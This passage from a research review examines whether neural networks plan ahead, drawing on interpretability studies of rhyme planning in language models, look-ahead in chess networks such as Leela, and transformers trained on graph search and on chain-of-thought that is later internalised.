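If one number in the activations averages 0.2 for "-ight" lines and 0.8 for "-ake" lines, steering adds 0.9 to it. The researchers added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, then let the model write the second line normally. They sampled 50 completions for each of the 20 remaining lines, or 1,000 couplets per rhyme sound.

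Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. The exceptions were a few of the models that were worst at rhyming.

To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line of a couplet leads to its rhyme without the first line. One of their example couplets, outside the ten rhyme sounds, begins with a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", and Gemma 2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model fill in the missing word. If the second line sets up the rhyme, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes. All the models scored above this chance level. The researchers also steered the models towards new rhymes. In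 the brick couplet, steering towards "-ain" changed the ending to "sun and rain". Steered lines led to their new rhymes at similar rates.

Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B produce much of steering's effect on the second line. On the brick couplet without steering, the model's raw score for the start of "every trick" was 2.6 higher than for the start of "sun and rain". With steering, "sun and rain" led by 5.48. When the researchers removed the steering and patched in only the steered outputs of these two heads, "sun and rain" led by 4.61, a shift 89% as large as the one from full steering. In the other three couplets they examined, the heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the shift. Both heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the choice of words only near the end of the second.

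These models mostly prepare a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. Maar and colleagues found that steering towards one of two words, "light" or "night", changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a rhyme sound worked much better. The "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore appears to be a more specific target than most open models use.

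### Qwen models that find the rhyme late

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen applied the transcoder method to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write both that word and a context that suits it. A larger Qwen model wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, or about 80% when matching vowels also counted.

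The circuit traced in Qwen-3 14B resembles improvisation for most of the line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "stayed" and the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid" as the second. It showed little sign of a target rhyme when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that respond when a line of verse is nearly over became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound of "stayed" were active. Similar sound features then became active in the second line and eventually led to "laid".

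Hanna and Ameisen checked this timing by strengthening the "nearly over" features at the start of the line. All the models except the smallest then produced a rhyme more than two words early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers weakened the features instead, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed.

Next, the researchers tried to change the later rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. They multiplied the activity of the original sound features by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is a moderate success, since the largest of the five models rhymed only about 60% of the time even without intervention. The sound features at the end of the first line therefore affect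 the later rhyme.

Steering also changed the middle of the line. To test whether the new middle made the new rhyme easier to reach, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. They concluded that these models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

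The larger models showed some signs of preparing short phrases. For example, Qwen-3 14B sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in the middle of children's stories, the model could write a phrase that led up to the chosen word, such as "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of its outputs contained the chosen word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

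### Information at the line break that most models do not use

The line break mattered in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but of the models Maar and colleagues tested, they could steer the rhyme effectively at that point only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined this difference in 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 70 billion weights. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from activations at different tokens, then tested the probes on 200 more couplets.

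In the larger models, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at the first word of the second line. The gap in accuracy grew with model size, most clearly in Gemma 3, where it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the information at the line break seems to be specific to rhyming.

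To find out whether the models use it, Ma and Rui turned to activation patching. They ran each model on pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They then replaced the activations at one token of the "fright" line with those from the "fear" line, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". Each figure below comes from 100 completions across five pairs, with all layers patched at once:

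| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in the study that clearly relied on the line break. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, patching the last word had a strong effect in the early layers but lost it around layer 30. At about the same layer, patching the line break began to have an effect, which peaked at 63%. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that route changed the rhyme in 57% of completions.

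The large effects at the last word are weak evidence of planning. Replacing the activations on "fright" with those for "fear" effectively changes the word that the model has to rhyme with. A model that selected its rhyme only at the end of the new line, based on that earlier word, would respond in the same way. Steering at the last word has the same weakness, so forward planning there may mean only that the model stores which sound to match.

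Even an effect at the line break could come from a copy of the first line's rhyme sound. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger because the features represent particular words that do not appear in the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui changed only the rhyme, so their result shows where the model keeps the rhyme information but not that it has chosen a word.

Smaller models make no detectable use of the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adapted the Haiku intervention to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In one experiment, Jacopin injected a word at the line break and let the model write the next line. Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with the injected word, so the steering was strong enough to determine the next word. Its influence had faded by the last word, and the rhyme showed no real shift.

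The choice of injected features could have caused this result. Jacopin chose them by the words they promote, which favours features that mean "write this word now" over features that represent a word to be written later. A second test avoided this problem by patching in all the activations at the line break from a poem that differed only in the preceding rhyme word. Gemma 2 2B then switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference small enough to be chance. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so the model had information there that it did not use for the rhyme. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far the Haiku result extends, not as a refutation.

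### Why the studies disagree about the words in between

All the larger studies found some way to change the rhyme in advance. They differ mainly on whether the words before it prepare for it:

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Effect on the ending | Preparation in the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A particular word | Injected word in 70% of cases | Yes, in the examples |
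| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | A rhyme sound | Close to the normal rhyming rate in most models | Above chance in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen-3 models | A rhyme sound | About 40% at 8 and 14 billion weights | Little |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | The word to rhyme with | Strong at the last word, but at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |

The choice of models cannot fully explain why Maar and colleagues differ from Hanna and Ameisen, because both tested Qwen-3. Their tests of backward planning also differ. In the brick couplet, the normal second line has "enduring every" before its last word, and the steered line has "enduring sun and". Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so only these words could suggest an ending. "Sun and" strongly suggests "rain", so the line passes their test. Hanna and Ameisen would have kept steering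 towards "-ain" and compared how often the model completed each version with an "-ain" word.

The first test is more sensitive, because if the steering already pushes the model towards the new rhyme, it may hide a modest contribution from the words in between. But the first test is also easier to pass, since a set phrase such as "sun and rain" counts as backward planning even if the model prepared only the last three words. Hanna and Ameisen treat such phrases as local planning, distinct from planning a whole line.

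A model could also pass the first test without preparing a rhyme. Suppose it writes freely and ends the line as soon as a rhyming word happens to fit. If researchers then cut the line just before that word, the model will often supply a rhyme again. A score above chance therefore shows that lines lead naturally to their rhymes, but this may be partly because of where the model ended them.

The mechanisms suggest that the two groups found much the same behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme matter mostly towards the end of the line. Qwen-3 brings in the rhyme features when the line is nearly over. Both patterns fit a model in which the rhyme has little effect on the first part of a line and which prepares for it over the last few words.

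The Haiku result is harder to explain this way, because "rabbit" affected the word "like" and the structure of the whole line. One likely reason for this effect is that the target was a particular word. A line ending in "rabbit" needs a place for an animal. If the model has chosen only the sound "-ight", it can still finish with "light", "night", "bright" or many other words, so there is less need to adapt the line early. More capable models may be better at choosing the word itself in advance, since steering towards a particular word worked better in Gemma 3 27B than in Gemma 2 9B.

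Differences in tools add to the uncertainty. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so their steering probably changed only part of what the model represents. Lindsey and colleagues used a far larger transcoder, but showed selected lines and did not measure how well the middle of each line prepared for its ending. Running the fill-in test on steered lines from Claude 3.5 Haiku would make the results much easier to compare.

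### Other tasks and larger models

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler test of look-ahead. To write "an accountant", a model must use information about the noun one word before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

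In the successful cases, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in failed cases made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed, to test whether the noun features promote "an" directly as a word that often comes before the noun. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, including some that promote the right article.

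Small models can get a later word right without choosing the earlier words to fit it. Given a prompt saying that there were five dogs and four had left, they tended to write "there are 1 dog", with the correct number but the wrong verb.

Maar and colleagues found in all 23 models that steering towards a different answer also changed the choice between "a" and "an". They tried a harder case with Gemma 3 27B, which had to say how many of seven keys remain after four are lost. Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of completions and answer "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt instead, it never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. But this question was unusually easy to steer, and across the test questions the number changed in at most 9% of cases.

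Probes can also mislead in longer texts. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. Before Llama-3 8B wrote the sentence, a probe could predict which of four common animals it would name, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. They then patched in activations from the end of a prompt that had led to a different animal. This produced the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested. The sentences also contained little wording that suited one animal more than another. For example, "a small, curious" could come before almost any of them.

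Evidence from larger models is less complete. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into a written description. When applied to a couplet, they described Claude Opus 4.6 as planning to end on "rabbit" before it did so. Researchers can edit such a description, turn it back into activations and use the difference to steer the model. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* suggests that changing the rhyme this way worked about half the time. Otherwise, the model produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is some evidence that a larger model also uses an early rhyme word, but it does not show how far ahead the word shapes the line.

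Another method, the Jacobian lens, ranks words by how much an activation would, on average, raise their probability of appearing now or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent a small, changing set of such words. Suppressing these representations left the model's writing fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning, so unwritten words take part in its computation. But many of them name ideas that the model is using and may never write, such as "halfway" while it counts to five, so a highly ranked word is not necessarily one the model plans to write.

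### A word to aim for and a sequence of moves

The rhyme word that a language model represents at the line break resembles the future move in the chess network, because both are later choices that influence an earlier one. The resemblance is closest in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where representing "rabbit" makes "like" more probable several words before the end of the line. Most open models represent only the sound that the line has to match, which is more like a constraint on the last word than a choice of that word.

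None of these studies shows that a model represents the words between the line break and the rhyme before it writes them. The Sokoban network stores a push for every square along a box's route. A language model can reach its rhyme while storing much less, because the target rhyme only has to make suitable words a little more likely at each step. Many different lines can lead to "rabbit", and an awkward word rarely makes the rhyme impossible, whereas one bad push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable.

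A language model also stores its target differently from the Sokoban network, which can rewrite its existing plan. The activations the model computes at the line break stay fixed while it writes the line. It can compute a new target at a later word, but it cannot correct the old one.

The model has more than one candidate rhyme available, since suppressing "rabbit" brings out "habit". The experiments show that the sound of "grab it" activates both words and that the model favors one. It may favor "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the couplet as evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting. But that would require the model to work out what line could lead to each word and judge the results, which the experiments do not show.

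*Before the Choice* (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in several tasks, language models' internal representations keep information about correct continuations that the models did not write. The paper gives three possible reasons: the model may have worked out where each continuation leads, it may only represent facts about the task from which the options follow, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the options itself. Only the first would be a step towards internal search.

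In a more direct test, researchers could change the first line of a couplet so that only one of two candidate words can end a sensible second line, while keeping both words equally active at the line break. If the model then favoured that word before writing the second line, and stopped doing so when the researchers disrupted its representation of how the line might continue, it would be choosing between the words based on the continuation each would lead to.

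## Whether copying a search is what makes a network look ahead

Look-ahead has turned up in networks with very different kinds of training:

| Network | What training rewards | Search to copy | Look-ahead found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (T82) | Matching the visit shares of a search | Yes | Target squares of later moves, up to about the seventh |
| DRC | Finishing Sokoban levels quickly | No | Routes for boxes, often 50 steps ahead |
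| Language models | Predicting the next word of a text | No | A rhyme sound or word, up to a line ahead |

The DRC learned to plan routes without a search to copy, so a network can learn look-ahead without one. Leela was trained to copy a search and also looks ahead, but that doesn't show that the search labels caused its look-ahead. Comparing it with the DRC doesn't isolate the labels' effect, because the two networks play different games and have different architectures, and none of these studies changed only the labels.

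The table also makes the routes look more separate than they are. Leela's layers also learn to predict who will win, which depends on later moves. Language models learn from text written by people, and a poet may well choose the rhyme before writing the line. The DRC is the clearest case of look-ahead learned without a teacher, because it was never shown a solution.

### Why search labels might teach look-ahead, and why they might not

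In the knight puzzle, a search gives the sacrifice most of its visits because the rook can then give checkmate on h4. If a piece on h6 blocks the check, the search mostly visits other moves instead. A network that responds only to the knight and the hemmed-in king responds to both boards in the same way.

Suppose the target for the sacrifice is 0.9 on the first board and 0.1 on the second, and all other moves count as one. A network that ignores the rook's later move can do no better than output 0.5 on both boards, for an average loss of 0.69. A network that takes that move into account can match both targets, which lowers the loss to 0.33. Training therefore favours computing something about h4.

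Training on search labels rewards look-ahead in every position and for every move. A game's result is a much less precise label, because one result covers dozens of moves, both good and bad. But the result also depends on later moves, so training on it can reward look-ahead too.

The argument against is that the loss is an average over all positions, so a rare tactic has little effect on it. If one position in fifty contains a tactic like this, look-ahead lowers the average loss by only 0.007, and a few learned patterns may achieve most of that with less computation. The network could learn the exceptions one by one without following any line to its end, as in the pattern-recognition objection to Leela's look-ahead. The Go network Leela Zero learned from search results and still learned a shortcut for ladders.

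Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should itself be called a planner. The answer hardly matters for strong play in familiar positions, but it matters for predicting what the network will do elsewhere, because two networks can agree on every ordinary position and differ on an unusual one. Chess networks have also not reached that level of imitation. T82 misses moves that its teacher finds in the forgotten puzzles, and a very large-scale attempt to copy the engine Stockfish also fell short.

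### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion labels, each an estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. A single Stockfish process would have taken about 24 years to produce them.

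The largest network has 16 layers and 270 million weights. It takes a board position and one move, and predicts which of 128 ranges the estimate falls into. To play, a program runs the network on each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value. The program does not try out sequences of moves itself.

| Player | Run-time search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
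| Transformer with 270 million weights | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's T82, policy only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela's T82 with 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish as it labelled the data | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign in lost positions where programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had some help, because Stockfish chose among its five best moves when they all scored above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning.

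Memorised positions can't explain this strength, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues take the result as a sign that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The network certainly approximates the output of that evaluation, but it's less clear whether it approximates the search behind it, since general patterns would also carry over to new positions.

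Some of the network's failures suggest that its look-ahead is short or unreliable. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder explained the loss. In one game, it captured a pawn on h3 with a bishop, and White replied by moving a pawn to g4 and took the bishop with the queen a turn later. In another, it strongly favoured giving up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish preferred the other side. One move later, its evaluation matched Stockfish's. T82's value estimates also change sharply once a sacrifice is on the board. In both cases, a search one or two moves deep could have used the better estimate.

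Another failure comes from the labels. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of turns, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to a winning chance of 100%. As a result, the labels did not train the network to prefer a checkmate in three turns to one in five. It could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and it sometimes drew or lost because of this.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied how long Stockfish searched when labelling the training data for networks with 9 million weights. Puzzle accuracy stayed between 83.3% and 85.4%, with no upward trend, for search times between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds per move. This may be evidence that longer searches don't teach more look-ahead. However, even the shortest search probably goes deeper than such a small network can look ahead, so the experiment didn't include labels from searches too shallow to reward look-ahead.

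The form of the labels mattered more. With equal amounts of data, networks that learned only Stockfish's best move finished at least 250 Elo points behind those that learned its estimates of the winning chances. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best move alone contains too little information. Leela's visit shares contain more information because they cover every move.

No published study seems to have examined this transformer's internals. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews interpretability work on AlphaZero, Leela and two other chess networks, but mentions none on this one. Mészáros and colleagues trained their own network of the same size and on the same data, but tested only how it played.

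The methods Jenner and colleagues used on T82 should transfer fairly easily, because the transformer's input also has a separate position for each square. The weights are public, and the two networks play about equally well without search. If patching the third move's target square had a similar effect in both, Leela's look-ahead would be less likely to depend on details of MCTS or of Leela's design.

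### What small networks learn from correct answers

In small artificial tasks, researchers can control the training examples and trace much of the algorithm the network learns. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The model received a shuffled list of the tree's connections, a starting node and a goal, and had to write out the path. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

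In the small tree below, the network starts at A and has to reach G.

```
A
├── B
│   ├── D
│   │   └── G  (goal)
│   └── E
└── C
```

The network works backward from G. Its first layer stores each node's parent alongside the node. The second layer moves from G to its parent D, and the third from D to B. B is directly below A, so B is the next step. With six layers, the network can move up five levels this way.

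Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing an attention head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the replacement should make no difference. Performance stayed close to normal for paths of up to five steps.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the resulting path fragments at input positions it no longer needs, and joins them. It also has a fallback that favours child nodes with children of their own. The network therefore combines look-ahead with a heuristic, as Leela probably does.

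The network was trained on correct paths through trees, not records of a search. A tree has only one path from the root to the goal, so the label is the same however the researchers found it. These correct answers were enough for the network to learn to work back from the goal. But this procedure is simpler than a search, because each node below the root has only one parent and the network never has to choose between routes.

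In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next step towards a goal in graphs where a node can have several parents. They kept the network's design the same and changed the mix of training examples. Randomly generated graphs usually require looking only one or two steps ahead. A network trained on these did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead, although its training had included some such cases. Another network, trained on a mix that contained every look-ahead distance equally often and made shortcuts useless, was nearly perfect on all the kinds of graph they tested.

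This second network stores, for each node, a set of other nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so the distance covered can double each time. Like breadth-first search, this counts as a search.

Both networks were trained on correct next steps, but only one learned to search reliably. Whether shortcuts failed on the training examples can explain the difference, while the source of the labels can't. By the same reasoning, labels from a search would encourage look-ahead in chess to the extent that they make shortcuts fail more often than other labels do.

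Even with a good mix of examples, fewer training runs succeeded as Saparov and colleagues enlarged the graphs. Neither using larger networks nor letting the network write out its search one step at a time solved the problem. The shape of the graph also matters. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), accuracy stayed close to 100% as grid-shaped graphs grew, while graphs made of separate chains had too few connected pairs to learn from.

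In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models graphs with several equally long branches and asked them to name the first node on the branch that leads to the goal. They trained each model at one depth only and gave it no credit for intermediate steps. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off, reached seven from examples in its prompt, and newer models may go further.

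Models that had learned to look five steps ahead could then handle up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that finding the procedure is harder than carrying it out. Training on a mix of depths helps because the network can learn a step on easy problems and repeat it on harder ones. Saparov and colleagues trained their networks on such a mix, and some looked at least 15 steps ahead.

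Ordinary chess games also contain tactics of different lengths, from captures that win a piece at once to combinations several moves long. This mix may have helped Leela learn look-ahead gradually, regardless of where its labels came from.

### Written steps that training removes

Leela's training includes the result of a search but not its steps. Other researchers write out the steps, train a network on them and then shorten or delete them. _Beyond A*_, a 2024 paper on planning with transformers, describes Searchformer, a transformer trained on written records of A* searches. The researchers then retrained it on the shortest of its own records that ended in an optimal plan. In Sokoban, its final records were 26.8% shorter on average than those of A*, but the network still wrote out a search before answering.

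In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng and colleagues train a language model on worked solutions, then delete a few more tokens of each solution at every stage, until none are left and the model has to answer immediately. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) notes that this can work very well for multiplication, which models struggle to learn from answers alone. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a similar method works for parity, the task of deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. When the answer depends on 16 bits, the proof's training schedule needs only four stages.

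Models have more trouble learning to search without writing out the steps than learning to do arithmetic that way. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), models could learn to solve small mazes without writing out a search, but on larger mazes they did worse than models that wrote one out.

The worked steps clearly make some procedures easier to learn. Once they are removed, though, the loss depends only on the answer, so the network could replace the procedure with a shortcut. Researchers could check whether it has by probing the network for the deleted steps and altering its representations of them, as they did with future moves in Leela.

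A language model that practises written reasoning through reinforcement learning might also gradually learn to do part of it internally, without anyone deleting steps. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took models that can answer with or without a separate reasoning section and trained them with that section switched off. The largest, with 8 billion weights, improved from 17% to 43% on competition mathematics, possibly because it had learned to reason internally.

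But its answers also grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. The model had started to reason in the answer itself. When Zhu and colleagues reset the small part of its activations that distinguishes the two modes, 75% of the improvement disappeared. Most of the gain therefore came from reasoning that the model could already do and had moved into its answers.

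*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports this interpretation. By steering models without reasoning training, the researchers recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while training on a teacher's written solutions changes the mechanisms. If so, a teacher can affect how a network computes, but this teacher's solutions include its intermediate steps, while the output of Leela's search does not.

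A chess experiment comes closer to finding a gain in the weights. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to explain its moves, then replaced the explanations section by section with internal activations that the model feeds back to itself. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing these activations with a fixed vector or noise made no difference, so the improvement seems to be in the weights. However, the model did not get better at finding the best move. It learned more about which moves are legal, which requires little or no look-ahead.

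A model may also never have needed its written steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) followed reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, and in 19 of them the written reasoning influenced the answer less as training went on. On tasks where the reasoning ended up having little influence, training without it improved accuracy about as much as training with it. A decline in influence on such tasks is therefore not evidence that the steps moved into the weights.

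Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that the length of task language models can complete without written reasoning doubles about once a year, roughly half as fast as for software tasks with written reasoning. It attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The trend does not show how much of the remaining progress, if any, comes from reinforcement learning on written steps.

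### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out whether search labels cause look-ahead, researchers would have to change the labels and keep everything else the same. They could take a large set of chess positions, each with the move that someone played, and train copies of one transformer to predict a value for that move. The copies would differ only in where the value comes from:

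- **Search labels:** Stockfish's evaluation of the move after a long search.
- **Game outcomes:** the result of the game in which the move was played.
- **Shallow labels:** the balance of pieces after the opponent's best immediate capture.

In the knight puzzle, the search label would be a certain win. The outcome would usually be a win too, if the player found the checkmate. The shallow label would be the loss of a knight.

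Researchers would then patch and probe the third move's target square in every copy, with the same controls as in the Leela studies. The tests should include puzzles that a copy fails, because the copy trained on shallow labels would reject most sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues have already shown that look-ahead can be measured in such puzzles.

| Copies that look ahead | Most likely explanation |
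|---|---|
| Search labels only | A search teacher provides something that game results do not |
| Search labels and game outcomes | Any label that depends on later moves can be enough |
| All three | The positions or the architecture matter more than the labels |
| None | Leela's look-ahead needs more training, a larger network or a different design |

Playing strength could distort the comparison. Game results are noisy, so the copy trained on them would improve more slowly and might lack look-ahead only because it is weaker. Researchers could compare that copy with an earlier saved version of the search-trained copy that plays equally well. They should also train several copies with each kind of label, since Saparov and colleagues found that whether a network learns to search can depend on its random starting weights alone.

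Another set of copies could learn from labels produced by searches that stop after one, three, five or seven moves. If the copies learn look-ahead from the labels, those trained on deeper searches should look further ahead. If they all look equally far ahead, they did not learn it from the depth of the search.

Much of the material already exists, because Ruoss and colleagues have published their labelled positions and training code. For such comparisons, they used networks with 9 million weights and trained each one on four specialised chips. Networks of that size might be too small to develop Leela's kind of look-ahead, so researchers should first check that the search-trained copy has it. If it doesn't, they would need a larger network before they could learn anything about the labels from the other copies.
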